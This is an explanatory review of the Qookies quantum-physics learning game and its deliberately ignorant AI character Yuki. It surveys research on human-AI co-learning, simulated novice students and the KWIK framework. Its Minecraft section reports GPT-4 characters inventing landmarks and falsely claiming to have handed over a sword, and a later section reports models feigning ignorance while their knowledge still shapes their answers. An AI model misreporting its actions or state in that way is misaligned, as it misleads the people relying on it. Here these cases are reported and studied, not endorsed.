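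The researchers' own explanations also suggest causes other than Yuki's ignorance. A player who thinks using AI is cheating would presumably avoid an all-knowing Yuki at least as much. If anyone can finish the game without help, players have little reason to rely on any helper. And if players believed Yuki knew the answers, a sense of being fellow beginners can't have kept them thinking. Yuki's ignorance could still have had an effect by making help less available. That may be valuable, but a designer could get the same effect by limiting the number of hints.

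### A comparison that would settle it

A better experiment would separate these two explanations with three versions of Yuki, all with the same name, appearance and menus:

- The *learning* Yuki works as it does now. When it has no plan, it says that it doesn't know and hands the problem back.
- The *knowing* Yuki has the solution to every level and helps whenever the player asks.
- The *reluctant* Yuki also has every solution, and players know this. But the game runs the ordinary planner in the background, and whenever that planner has no plan, Yuki declines to help and tells the player to try it alone.

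The learning and reluctant versions would help and refuse in the same situations but give players different reasons for refusing. Any difference in how much players learned from the two would therefore come from playing with a fellow beginner. If players learned more with both than with the knowing version, and by the same margin, the benefit would come from rationing help. The language model's hints would also have to be matched across the two versions, or the learning Yuki would keep improvising where the reluctant one stays silent.

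The researchers would keep all players in their randomly assigned groups and ask them afterwards how much they thought Yuki knew. They could measure over-reliance by having every version give the same wrong suggestion at the same point, then counting how many players follow it. A few final levels without Yuki would show what players can do alone.

Such a study would have to be considerably larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly

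$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d = 0.3$ that is about 175 per group, or 525 in all. Using each player's first test score to sharpen the comparison would bring this down somewhat.

It would also need another test some weeks later. Wermann and colleagues gave the second test right after play, so their results can't show how much anyone remembered. Schrodt and colleagues still describe the design as "promoting lasting learning". In mid-2025 Nikola Merkas told Quantum Effects that early signs pointed to better recall than with text-based materials, but that the studies were still running. A comparison with text would test the game as a whole, not the effect of Yuki's ignorance.

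The team does not seem to have published follow-up results on Yuki since then. LMU's staff page *Caroline Wermann* describes continuing research on how people and the AI interact in the game, using eye tracking as well as questionnaires. Eye tracking could at least show whether players study what Yuki does or just wait for it to finish. The team's next large study instead tests whether being drawn into a story affects what people learn. Its 250 participants play the levels either with or without the story, according to the abstract in DPG's *Neue Konzepte I* (2026).

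Research from elsewhere does little to answer this question. Nikol Rummel and Sebastian Strauß reviewed the use of AI in group learning for the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. According to Ruhr University Bochum's summary (2026), they concluded that AI has promising potential but that the research behind it is "very sparse".

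## How have other projects let people and machines learn a task together?

The experiments closest to Qookies come from rescue robotics. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and Delft University of Technology pair people with simulated robots and make sure one partner knows something the other doesn't. People in these experiments learned a good deal about the robot, but this rarely made the pair much better at the task. In two of the main studies, the robot only appeared to learn, because the researchers had scripted its progress.

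### Teaching a robot between two missions

In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) introduced the "learning design pattern", a reusable template for an exchange that helps one partner learn from the other. Each pattern describes what the partners do, what abilities they need, when to use it and what could go wrong.

They tested two patterns in a simulated rescue mission after an earthquake. The robot checks buildings for damage and clears blocked entrances, the person treats the wounded, and either of them can carry victims to the command post. Halfway through, a second earthquake hits. The person has read in the instructions that earlier inspections near the earthquake no longer count, but the robot doesn't have this rule, so it keeps following its old list.

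With the first pattern, the person asks for a report on a puzzling action, and the robot shows the beliefs and goals behind it. With the second, the person fills the gap:

1. The person realises that the robot lacks a piece of knowledge, in this case what an earthquake does to nearby buildings.
2. The screen shows a half-finished rule that begins with an earthquake hitting the area.
3. The person completes the rule by choosing an object, a property and a value from concepts the robot already has. A correct rule changes the status of nearby buildings to "unknown".
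4. The robot adds the rule and shows step by step how its behaviour will change. After the next earthquake, it will first visit the buildings whose status is unknown.

Step 4 would be worth borrowing for a game because it lets the person notice that they have taught the wrong thing before the robot acts on it. After seeing one lever work, a character like Yuki could say what it expects the next lever to do, and the player could correct it.

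In the experiment, a researcher in another room controlled the robot following a strict protocol, while participants believed it was acting on its own. Of the 31 people in the analysis, 16 went through both patterns between two missions, and the other 15 went straight to the second mission. Afterwards, all 16 could explain what the robot had done after the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15. But both groups rated the teamwork about equally fluent (3.95 and 3.88 out of 5), and the patterns didn't improve performance. The average mission time fell by 16% in the group that used them and 24% in the other group, which had started out slower.

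The performance result doesn't show what a team gains when the robot learns. In the second mission, the robot responded correctly to the earthquake in both groups, whether or not anyone had taught it. Both groups therefore had equally good robots, but one group understood its robots better. Three of the 16 people wrote an incorrect rule, and their robots improved anyway.

Nine people who had taught the robot remarked that it had improved, compared with two in the other group, although it improved equally in both. Chan and Baskin argued in 1988 that researchers could study a companion's effect on students even if the companion didn't actually learn. This result gives their argument some support, since people seem quite ready to think a scripted robot is learning if they have just taught it.

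Participants were less ready to think of the lesson as knowledge. When asked how to fix the robot, 11 of the 16 proposed changing its behaviour, such as having it inspect the affected buildings straight after an earthquake. Only five proposed correcting what it knew. Changing the behaviour solves the immediate problem, but a robot that knows why the buildings need checking could use that knowledge elsewhere. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suspect that participants weren't interested in the robot's long-term development, understandably, since they would never see it again. Many also regarded it as a tool rather than a partner.

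### When each partner has something to teach

In a later study, *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (2025), van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues gave each partner two pieces of knowledge that the other lacked. The robot can tell when an earthquake is coming and shelters in a doorway. It also knows that opening a jammed door takes both partners. The person knows that mud slows walkers down and that carrying a severely wounded victim takes both partners. At the start, neither knows what the other is missing.

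The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to two groups. One group had only the robot's behaviour to guide them. The other also received messages from the robot if its behaviour wasn't enough. Before an earthquake, for example, the robot stands in a doorway. If the person doesn't follow, the robot explains that it is taking shelter. If that fails, it asks the person to walk to the nearest doorway. As a last resort, headquarters asks the person why the robot might be standing there. The messages stop as soon as the person responds.

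People in the second group could also send the robot explanations and requests about carrying victims. Those in the first group had to show it what they needed, but they could bring it over just by standing next to a wounded victim for a while.

After two training missions and a test mission, participants answered questions about what they had learned.

| What participants noticed or knew | Behaviour only (22 people) | Behaviour and messages (23 people) |
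|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 | 18 |
| Where the robot would shelter | 12 | 23 |
| Where to shelter themselves | 9 | 20 |
| That mud slowed the robot down | 7 | 15 |
| That the robot didn't know at first how to carry severely wounded victims | 14 | 14 |

The first four differences are statistically significant, but the three about earthquakes partly test whether people read their messages, since the robot had told them what it was doing. The last row matters more for a character that depends on the player to fill gaps in its knowledge, and the messages made no difference there. About a third of each group never noticed that the robot was missing something they knew.

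The behaviour-only group's answers also show how badly people can misread a silent partner. Many thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. One participant saw it walk through mud and concluded that robots, but not people, were allowed to do so.

The jammed door problem differs because the robot knows how to open the door but can't do so alone. It asks for help, much as Yuki asks for someone to switch on the laser behind the locked door. Nearly everyone learned to help with the door, with or without messages, so this task couldn't show a difference between the groups.

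Better knowledge again did little to improve performance. People in the message group were caught in earthquakes less often (8.5 times on average, against 11.1), but this measures the behaviour that the robot asked for in its messages. No other performance measure differed significantly. People who received messages did not rate the collaboration as more fluent, and they reported a higher mental load (9.7 against 6.6 on a scale up to 20). Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra load may reflect learning that would help with more training. That could be true, but testing it would take a longer experiment, and the messages may simply have been one more thing to deal with.

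The robot's side of the learning was still scripted. After carrying one severely wounded victim with the person, it would come over by itself for the next one. Unlike a planner that really learns, it couldn't draw the wrong lesson from that experience.

### A robot that learns while the person does

A smaller experiment used a robot that did learn during the task. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) had people and a virtual robot free an earthquake victim from under a pile of rocks. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones. But the person could see when removing one rock would drop another on the victim's head, and the robot lacked that common sense.

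The robot doesn't start from nothing. It has three ready-made routines: picking up everything, a more passive routine for large rocks, and breaking rocks. What it has to learn is which routine to use in each of the task's four phases. It does this with a simple version of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for using routine $a$ in phase $s$. In its standard form, Q-learning updates the score after each experience:

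$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next phase, $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the score, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The robot's reward gets worse as a phase takes longer and as the victim suffers more harm.

The robot has only 12 scores to learn, one for each of three routines in each of four phases, which makes learning feasible in eight short runs. All scores start at zero and all rewards are negative, so any routine the robot has tried scores lower than one it hasn't. It therefore tries all three routines in the first three runs, and from the fourth run it picks the one with the highest score.

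Through these scores, the rock-clearing robot learns how well each routine works with the person it is playing with, without any explicit model of them. If someone keeps getting in the way when the robot breaks rocks, the score for breaking rocks falls. Yuki's object models lack this information because they describe things like what a lever does, which is the same whoever is playing.

The drawback is that the robot can't distinguish a bad routine from a good one that its partner hasn't got used to yet. It first scores each routine on a run in which the person may be seeing it for the first time. Even if the person would have handled rock-breaking well after some practice, the robot may already have switched to something else. This is a general problem when both partners learn at once, because each is learning about a partner who is still changing.

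The main analysis used data from 22 of the 24 participants. They played an easy level five times and a harder one three times. The robot came to favour picking up everything in the easy level and used the other two routines more in the harder one. What it learned also depended slightly on whether the person adapted to it. According to van Zoelen and colleagues, people who learned to work with a particular routine allowed the robot to stick with it.

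People's ratings of the teamwork fell after the first run, rose in the fourth, fell again when the harder level began and then recovered. The order in which the robot used its routines probably explains much of this apparent learning curve. The first routine was the easiest to work with, and the robot then switched to two that people found hard to understand. The experiment had no comparison group working with a robot that didn't learn, so it can't show how much the robot's learning helped.

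The same approach can work with a physical robot. *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen's doctoral thesis from November 2025, describes a robot arm that learned to hand over an object while six people learned to work with it. Three of the six human-robot pairs met all five requirements for co-learning: a shared goal, learning at the same time, dependence on each other, the ability to adapt, and behaviour that the partner can understand.

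### Writing down what works

Across the thesis, pairs usually settled into one way of working for a while, then switched suddenly to another because of something in the task, rather than improving gradually. Van Zoelen calls these stable ways of working "collaboration patterns". In the rock-clearing task, for instance, some people alternated between moving rocks and waiting for the robot to do its part.

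Researchers write learning design patterns beforehand to bring about learning, whereas collaboration patterns arise between the partners while they work. The partners may not be aware of a collaboration pattern, and they often drop one that was working well.

The thesis therefore adds a "Collaboration Book", in which a person can describe a pattern in terms that both they and the machine can use. The machine can then carry out its part whenever the pattern applies. The book provides the second stage of van Zoelen's definition of co-learning, in which partners keep up what works by communicating about it. In practice, the communication is mostly one-way, because the person spots the pattern and writes it down. The thesis leaves pattern recognition by the machine to future work.

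In an experiment comparing teams with and without the book, teams that had it improved more over time, and people rated the collaboration much more highly. The performance advantage disappeared in more complex situations. People also began to use the book to direct the machine, which disrupted the mutual adaptation seen in teams without it. The book was supposed to complete co-learning, but it pushed the machine towards the role of an assistant. A game designer might not mind, as long as players enjoy it and still learn. But if the player and the character are meant to work things out together, letting the player write the character's instructions could defeat that aim.

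Written patterns might also help an experienced pair pass on what they have learned to a new pair. Copying the rock-clearing robot's scores would transfer only what the robot learned, and those scores depend on a partner who already knows how to work with it. A written pattern could describe what the new person should do as well. The thesis's research questions don't cover this kind of transfer.

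### When players see what the characters can't

People and characters sometimes make up for each other's limitations even when nobody designed the game for it. In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 28 Microsoft employees play a half-hour quest with two characters run by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Elena, a village healer, asks the player to rescue her friend Alaric from an island full of spiders. Alaric then wants the player to find his sword.

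The researchers had equipped the characters to answer the player's questions about the game and, between them, to dig up materials and fight monsters. But players also helped the characters surprisingly often. GPT-4 received only text and a little information from the game, so the characters usually couldn't tell what was going on around them. Players warned Elena about a zombie and told Alaric to get out of a hole. When Alaric was stuck in a pit, he asked for some blocks to step on, and the player put them there.

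But the characters didn't reliably recognise what they were missing. Elena insisted she was safe while a spider attacked her. Alaric claimed to be right next to a player who could see that he wasn't, and gave another player directions using made-up landmarks.

The characters did better when the game software told them about a failure. If Elena's command to hand over some cobblestone failed, the software reported this to GPT-4, and Elena could admit that something had gone wrong. The software did not report where Alaric was standing, so the language model made up a plausible answer. The reports didn't catch everything, and Alaric twice said he had handed over a sword that he was still holding. This supports telling Yuki's language model when the planner has found nothing.

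Only seven of the 28 players finished the quest. Some ran out of time or struggled with the building, while others gave up because Elena helped less than they had hoped. Much of this is now out of date, because today's leading models can interpret images and developers can give them far more information about the game. A character that could see more would need less help from the player, so the two-way help in this study may have come mostly from the technology's limits. A designer who wants to keep it would have to limit the character on purpose, as Qookies does.

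### The designs side by side

In this table, a handover means passing a step or a problem to the other partner, for whatever reason.

| Design | What the AI knows at the start | How it learns | Who starts the handover | Was learning measured on both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qookies | Nothing about the puzzles; its language model has general knowledge | Stores what objects do after one observation | The character, when it has no plan or can't reach something | No, only the player's |
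| Rescue robot, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues | Its job, except for one rule about earthquakes | It doesn't; its improvement is scripted | The researchers, who schedule the lesson between missions | No, only the person's |
| Rescue robot, van den Bosch and colleagues | Two of the four things that the team needs to know | Switches to new behaviour once the person shows or tells it, as scripted | Either partner, or headquarters | No; the person's in detail, the robot's only as a scripted yes or no |
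| Rock-clearing robot, van Zoelen and colleagues | Three ready-made routines | Updates its scores from rewards | Nobody formally; each waits for the other or steps in | Yes, through the robot's scores and the person's behaviour |
| Collaboration Book, van Zoelen | A shared vocabulary for describing patterns | Adapts during the task and takes on patterns that the person writes down | Mostly the person | Partly, through the person's awareness of patterns and the team's results |
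| Minecraft quest, Rao and colleagues | A great deal about Minecraft, little about its surroundings | It doesn't, beyond what the conversation contains | Either partner | No |

Only the rock-clearing study tracked both partners' learning in any detail, and its researchers inferred the person's learning from behaviour and interviews rather than a test of knowledge. The Qookies developers could measure both partners' learning more directly with fairly little extra work, because they already test the players and could use the planner's stored models to see what Yuki had learned by the same point in the game.

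### How common are characters that learn?

Characters that learn a task during play still seem to be rare in research. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) maps 42 papers on characters and similar agents that run on language models. It lists no type of design in which a character learns alongside a player. The nearest type combines reinforcement learning with a language model and appears in two of the papers.

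Memory is more common than learning. The character had a short-term memory in about 60% of the papers and a long-term one in 31%. In 38%, the character could also reflect, which usually means that the language model reviews earlier events and draws conclusions from them. A character with these features might remember that the player dislikes spiders without getting better at fighting them. Others may well use their memory to improve at a task, so learning characters probably appear in more than two of the papers and well under a third.

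Even that would overstate how many learn with a player, because Mian and colleagues also included agents that explore virtual worlds for researchers, without a human player. Seventeen papers combined a language model with some kind of planner, so Yuki's basic division of labour is not unusual, but it is unusual for the planner to start out without the answers.

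## Is it like two pupils building knowledge together?

The Qookies developers compare playing with Yuki to collaborative knowledge construction, in which partners put their ideas into words, question them and reach an understanding that neither had alone. They take the idea from *Fostering collaborative knowledge construction with visualization tools* (Fischer, Bruhn and colleagues, 2002), which describes four processes. Yuki can do some of what a fellow pupil does, such as drawing out the player's ideas and combining what the two have found. It is much weaker at disagreeing, and only half of it is really a beginner.

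### What pupils do when they work together

These are the four processes, with made-up lines from Qookies:

- Externalising means putting into words what one knows about the task. A player might tell Yuki, "The B lit up when I switched the lever on."
- Eliciting means getting the partner to do the same. Yuki might ask, "What did you do to the laser?"
- Conflict-oriented consensus building means reaching agreement by working through a disagreement. The player might object, "It can't be that lever, because it's already on and the T is still dark."
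- Integration-oriented consensus building means reaching agreement by combining views. Yuki might suggest, "You've worked out the laser and I've worked out the levers, so let's use both."

Combining views can go wrong if the partners only think they agree, which Fischer and colleagues call an illusionary consensus. Suppose a player thinks a quantum lever is flicking quickly between on and off. Yuki describes the lever as "on and off at the same time", the player replies "exactly", and they carry on with different ideas of what it does.

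Fischer and colleagues tested whether a drawing tool could encourage the four processes. They put 32 educational psychology students into 16 pairs and asked each pair to assess lesson plans using theories of motivation and draw its solution on a shared screen. Eight pairs, chosen at random, used an ordinary drawing program. The other eight used a structured tool with one area for theory, another for facts about the lesson, and lines for positive and negative connections. The researchers counted what the partners said to each other during the second of three cases.

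| Average number of utterances per pair | Structured tool | Ordinary drawing program |
|---|---|---|
| Externalising | 102.0 | 76.9 |
| Eliciting | 15.1 | 10.3 |
| Conflict-oriented | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| Integration-oriented | 20.4 | 15.4 |

Only the difference in conflict reached the usual level of significance. Even with the structured tool, conflict made up just 6% of these utterances, so two pupils working well together don't spend much of their time arguing. (The coding was also fairly loose. Any rejection of something on topic counted as conflict, and any agreement counted as integration, so a bare "okay" could qualify.)

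The structured tool led to better joint work. Pairs who used it mentioned theoretical concepts nearly five times as often, and experts gave the top rating to five of their eight solutions, compared with one of eight in the other group. But the students didn't learn more individually. When they worked on a case alone afterwards, both groups used more concepts correctly than before and improved by about the same amount.

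The gap between partners did narrow with the structured tool. Their individual scores differed by under two concepts on average, compared with almost five with the ordinary program, where one partner often got most of the benefit. A later study, Fischer and Mandl's *Knowledge Convergence in Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning* (2005), found that a structured tool helped learners use more appropriate knowledge but didn't lead them to share more of it afterwards.

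Sixteen pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect on individual learning. Nobody in the 2002 study worked alone throughout, so it can't show whether having a partner helped. But the study suggests that a player and Yuki could get better at solving levels together without the player understanding more physics.

### Why talking should teach more than watching

A better reason to expect learning from dialogue comes from ICAP, the ranking of learning activities that the Qookies team used to sort players' messages. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) connects each level to a different change in the learner's knowledge. The Qookies examples in this table are illustrations.

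| Level | Example in Qookies | What the learner does with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Watching Yuki switch on a lever | Stores it separately from other knowledge |
| Active | Moving the lever | Connects it to what they already know |
| Constructive | Explaining why the lever works, or predicting what a new kind of lever will do | Infers something that the game hasn't told them |
| Interactive | Exchanging explanations with a partner | Infers something from the partner's inferences as well as their own |

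Someone who has only stored a piece of information can still hold a belief that contradicts it. Chi and Wylie retell the case of a pupil who had read about blood clotting and could explain that platelets form a scab. But when the researcher asked for the pupil's own theory, the pupil said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. In the same way, a player could finish a level by copying Yuki and still believe that the quantum lever flickers.

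According to Chi and Wylie, dialogue should teach the most because each partner can build on conclusions that the other wouldn't have reached alone. For this to work, both have to contribute new ideas and take turns often. If one partner does most of the reasoning while the other agrees, the first probably learns more.

Chi and Wylie allow a computer to be the partner as long as it responds to the content, so Yuki could qualify. *AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* goes further and classes the chat as interactive because players *can* use it to discuss concepts. But Chi and Wylie judge an activity by what learners actually produce, and the players in the study typed no hypotheses at all. (The coding may have been a little harsh on them. It treats questions about concepts as passive, while Chi and Wylie list asking questions among the constructive activities.)

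It's not surprising that a chat box alone didn't produce this kind of dialogue. Chi (2018) describes a five-year project that trained schoolteachers in ICAP, and even these teachers struggled to design interactive activities and get pupils to engage in them.

### How Yuki compares with a fellow pupil

Yuki can put some of what it has learned into words, since its software can turn a plan into a sentence. But the planner's model of an object contains no explanation, so it might predict that a quantum lever set to "both" will light a letter without including the reason. The language model can produce a paragraph about superposition, the quantum state that the lever stands for, but the published design includes no check that the paragraph fits the lever. The player has to connect the prediction with the theory, which could be a very good exercise if the game asked players to do it.

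Yuki also gives players little reason to put what *they* know into words. The planner learns by watching, so a player can teach it about a lever without typing anything. A pupil who saw the same thing might well ask why the player did it.

One lecturer noticed a similar gap in a business game for engineering students. *AI Combines, Humans Socialise* (Benkeltoum, 2026) reports that AI tools helped students combine and reword written knowledge, but students still relied mainly on each other, reflection and instructors to turn experience into words. This is weak evidence because it is one person's account of two sessions with AI and about twenty without it, but it fits what one would expect from Yuki's design.

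Deferring helps most with eliciting, because the player can fill a gap that Yuki admits to. Fischer and colleagues expected their structured tool to work similarly, since a concept with no connections would prompt a partner to supply one. But Yuki's request may elicit only an action. "Please turn on the laser" would count as eliciting in Fischer and colleagues' coding, yet the player can comply without explaining anything. Yuki could instead ask, "What do you think will happen when you turn it on?" Yuki would have a real reason to ask this if the planner had no model of the laser.

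The biggest gap is the lack of disagreement. Schrodt and colleagues describe no way for Yuki to challenge a player's idea, and in the full design the planner simply accepts what a player says about the game. Players can find out they are wrong by playing, for example when a lever does nothing. But they won't find out if they get the right result for the wrong reason, like the player who thinks the quantum lever flickers. A fellow pupil might ask that player why the letter isn't flickering too.

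The language model probably has enough knowledge of physics to ask this, but it may need prompting. Song, Guo and Lin (2026) warn in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* that language models often confirm a learner's assumptions instead of exposing misconceptions. If the player says that a lever controls the T but the planner's model predicts that it controls the I, the software could report the mismatch to the language model before accepting the player's claim. Yuki would then have a specific reason to disagree.

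The planner is better at integration, since its plans can combine what it learned from the player with what it learned by acting. But it combines them internally, so a player who only watches the result misses this useful step. And when Yuki agrees with a player in conversation, the agreement may come from a language model that is good at sounding agreeable.

A shared notebook might help with several of these problems. Yuki could use the planner's models to fill one page with what the two have seen, and the player could fill the other with why they think it happened. The notebook would resemble the structured tool that Fischer and colleagues tested and make disagreements easier to spot. Their results give some hope for livelier discussions and better joint solutions, but less for individual learning.

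### Only half a beginner

When two pupils puzzle over a lever, usually neither is pretending not to understand it. Yuki's planner also has real gaps in its information, but its language model probably contains more information about qubits than most players have.

Withholding a level's solution also doesn't stop the language model from working it out. If its prompt mentions empty slots, unused levers and dark letters, the model can easily suggest putting the levers in the slots. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model would be considerably better at this kind of guess. Upgrading the language model could therefore make Yuki less ignorant, even if the developers gave the model no more information than they do now.

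### Telling a model to play the beginner

A developer could also tell the model to act as if it didn't know the physics, but research on simulated pupils suggests that this works poorly. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with Norwegian pupils on reading comprehension questions. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might sometimes be wrong. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 scored 69%, while all six models scored above 95%. The stronger models from OpenAI and Google scored even higher than the smaller ones, which made them less realistic.

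Limiting the information available to the model worked better. When Balog and Bakken had it extract a restricted number of points from each text and answer using only those, its results came closer to the pupils'. The same idea could help Yuki, since a language model given only what the planner had learned would have less information about the level to leak. It would still have knowledge of the physics, though.

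Pretending is harder in conversation. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied teachers practising with simulated pupils. Each pupil had a profile listing what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. The researchers examined only 130 conversations in which the pupil had broken its profile at least once, so their figures don't show how common this is overall. The slips usually involved the pupil knowing too much. In a subtraction exercise, for instance, 67% involved knowledge or methods that the pupil wasn't meant to have.

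Xu and colleagues then recreated the situations that had led to these slips. In the subtraction exercise, the original model slipped again 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's question, and 70% to 90% of the time when it also had the earlier conversation in some form. Some of this increase is expected, because the researchers had selected moments when the model slipped during those conversations. Still, a developer who tests a character only with single questions could easily underestimate how often it slips.

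More capable models generally slipped less in this study, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. This is probably because Xu and colleagues gave their models specific misconceptions to follow, which partly tests how well a model follows instructions, whereas the models in the reading test had to work out for themselves what a ten-year-old would get wrong.

A co-learner would be even harder to simulate. Xu and colleagues counted it as a slip if a pupil with a fixed profile learned from the teacher, but a co-learner is supposed to learn from its partner. It would have to use everything the player had shown it while ignoring everything else it knew.

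A model can also deny knowing something while its knowledge affects its behaviour. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as people who had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organisations. When asked directly, the models never claimed to know them. But when the real facts about an item were favourable, the models rated it about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale than made-up items with similar names. If the made-up names were a fair match, the models' knowledge was still affecting their ratings. A game character with this problem could say it knew nothing about a laser and still steer the player towards it.

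This makes it hard to check the character's honesty by asking it questions. It's also unclear whether the character should pretend at all. These experiments measure how well the pretence holds up, but none of them tests how a learner reacts to discovering it. If Yuki claimed never to have heard of qubits, that would be false, and the player could find out by asking a few physics questions. It would be more honest for Yuki to say, "I've read about superposition, but I've never seen what this lever does." That's a fair description of how the two halves of Yuki work, and it still gives the player something to find out.

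### Removing knowledge, or inventing something new

Song and colleagues applied machine unlearning, further training meant to suppress selected knowledge, to a small language model called Mistral 7B. At the stronger settings, its accuracy on Python programming questions fell from around 85% to below 50%. Training it on explanations from a second language model, which acted as its coach, then restored some of the lost accuracy.

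This changes the model itself, so it should hold up better than having the model pretend not to know. But the training pushes the model towards plausible wrong answers, so the result may be more like a pupil with misconceptions than one who has never studied the subject. Each lesson also requires more training, which would be awkward in a phone game where players expect Yuki to learn about a lever immediately.

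Another option is to teach the model something that didn't exist before. Patania, Annese and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Naturally*, used ten alien species with five characteristics each, making 50 facts. One copy of GPT-4o knew all the facts and taught them to another copy that started with none. (GPT-4o had also written the first draft of the species, so the learner might have found some of them easier to guess than a human would.)

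The way the two talked made a large difference to how much the learner retained. When the teacher explained the general categories first and then gave examples, the learner could reproduce about 46 of the 50 facts afterwards. When the learner had to get the information by asking questions, it could reproduce only about 25. This matters for a character like Yuki, because a beginner may not know what to ask. How well the learner recited the facts also didn't predict how efficiently it used them in a guessing game. Since both partners were language models, the experiment can't show what a human would have learned by teaching one.

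Qookies could use invented material for its puzzles, but inventing rules for qubits would teach players something false. The developers can decide which lever lights which letter, and reading about quantum mechanics won't reveal the answer. Yuki can therefore be a real beginner at the laboratory puzzles, but it would have to pretend not to know the physics unless the model were damaged.

### How much should a companion know?

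In *The Competence of Learning Companion Agents*, Hietala and Niemirepo (1998) gave young schoolchildren several learning companions for elementary mathematics, some strong and some weak. They concluded that children would be more motivated to collaborate if they could choose from a mixed group. Chou (2002) reports that the study used two companions of each kind, and that extraverts and children with lower IQ scores preferred to ask the weak ones. One level of competence may therefore not suit everyone, though children don't necessarily learn more from the companions they like asking.

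Uresti and du Boulay (2004), in *Expertise, motivation and teaching in learning companion systems*, measured learning directly. They expected students of Boolean algebra, the mathematics of true and false, to benefit from a companion that knew less than they did if the students taught it. They tested two companions with different levels of expertise, each with two ways of motivating the student. Students behaved differently across these conditions, but their learning gains didn't differ significantly. As in the Qookies study, changing the companion had a clearer effect on something other than test scores.

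The companion that students taught was a teachable agent, a machine pupil designed to help its human teacher learn. In Betty's Brain, one of the best-known examples, learners teach a virtual character by drawing a map of concepts and the links between them, which gets them to set out what they know. Song and colleagues describe a "protégé effect", in which learners try harder because they feel responsible for the agent's progress. Yuki can learn by watching, so its players don't have to set out what they know.

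How the learner teaches may also matter. *Chrysalis* (2025), which describes a system for comparing teaching an AI with learning from one, cites a study by Love and colleagues in which teaching an agent in one's own words worked better than choosing from ready-made sentences but took longer. This fits ICAP, in which choosing from a menu is only "active" learning, while composing an explanation can be "constructive".

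Results from a real course are less clear. *Learning by Teaching* (2025) describes computer science students who taught language models as part of four assignments. They did significantly better than earlier classes on assignments (p = .028) and projects (p = .018), but not on exams (p = .69). The researchers suggest that four assignments were too few to affect exam results. Or the later students may have had better AI tools for their coursework, which would raise assignment and project scores but do little for exams. A comparison with earlier classes can't separate these explanations.

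The most useful idea Qookies could take from teachable agents may be to have Yuki learn some things only from what the player says. Yuki could watch the player use a quantum lever and ask why the lever works. If the player answered that the lever was flickering, the language model could turn this into a prediction: "Then the letter should flicker too. Shall we check?"

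## How can the character tell that it does not know enough?

A character can't check directly whether it knows enough, because it would need the right answer to compare with its own. It has to rely on signals the software can compute, such as whether the planner found a plan or the language model's stated confidence. These signals work fairly well when something is missing or looks strange, but badly when the character has learned something false, which is a real danger if it stores a rule after a single observation.

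### Answer correctly or admit ignorance

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out what a learner should ideally do. In their framework, KWIK for short, a program receives inputs one at a time and has to predict an output for each. For an input $x$ with true output $y$, it either gives an answer $\hat y$ or outputs "I don't know", and it then gets to observe the output. It has to meet two conditions:

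- Every answer must be accurate to within a chosen margin, $|\hat y - y| \le \varepsilon$. One worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$.
- The number of admissions must stay within a fixed bound, whatever inputs arrive and in whatever order. Otherwise a program could pass by never answering anything.

The simplest KWIK learner memorises the outcomes it has seen. Suppose a game has six objects and three actions, and each action always has the same effect on the same object. The learner keeps a table with $6 \times 3 = 18$ cells, all blank at first. When it has to predict an outcome whose cell is blank, it answers "I don't know", observes what happens and fills the cell in. It gives that answer at most 18 times and never makes a wrong prediction.

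This depends on the effects being fixed. If an action worked only some of the time, the learner would have to estimate a probability, and Li and colleagues give the number of observations that this takes as

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

To get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, that is 185 observations for a single combination.

Generalising reduces the 18 admissions. If the six objects are all levers and the learner assumes that all levers work alike, it needs only three admissions, one for each action. With four levers and two lasers, it needs six. But if one lever works backwards, this assumption will lead the learner to give a wrong answer about it without warning.

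Another algorithm from Li and colleagues shows how often a learner might have to admit ignorance if it generalises but still allows for exceptions. The algorithm keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits its observations so far, and answers when they all predict the same output. Otherwise, it admits ignorance, observes the output and removes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each admission removes at least one, so a list that starts with $|H|$ hypotheses allows at most $|H|-1$ admissions.

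In one example, a bar has six patrons, one of whom starts a fight whenever he's there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The six patrons can form 64 different groups, but there are only 30 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so an owner trying to predict fights needs to say "I don't know" at most 29 times instead of 64.

Suppose the hypotheses about the levers allow for one exception among the 18 combinations. As long as every result fits the pattern, any combination the learner hasn't tried could still be the exception. It may have to admit ignorance about all 18, in which case the hypotheses no longer reduce the number of admissions. The learner can make fewer admissions only by ruling out possibilities in advance, and its accuracy is guaranteed only if it was right to rule them out. Li and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list, and they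 leave the case where it isn't as an open problem.

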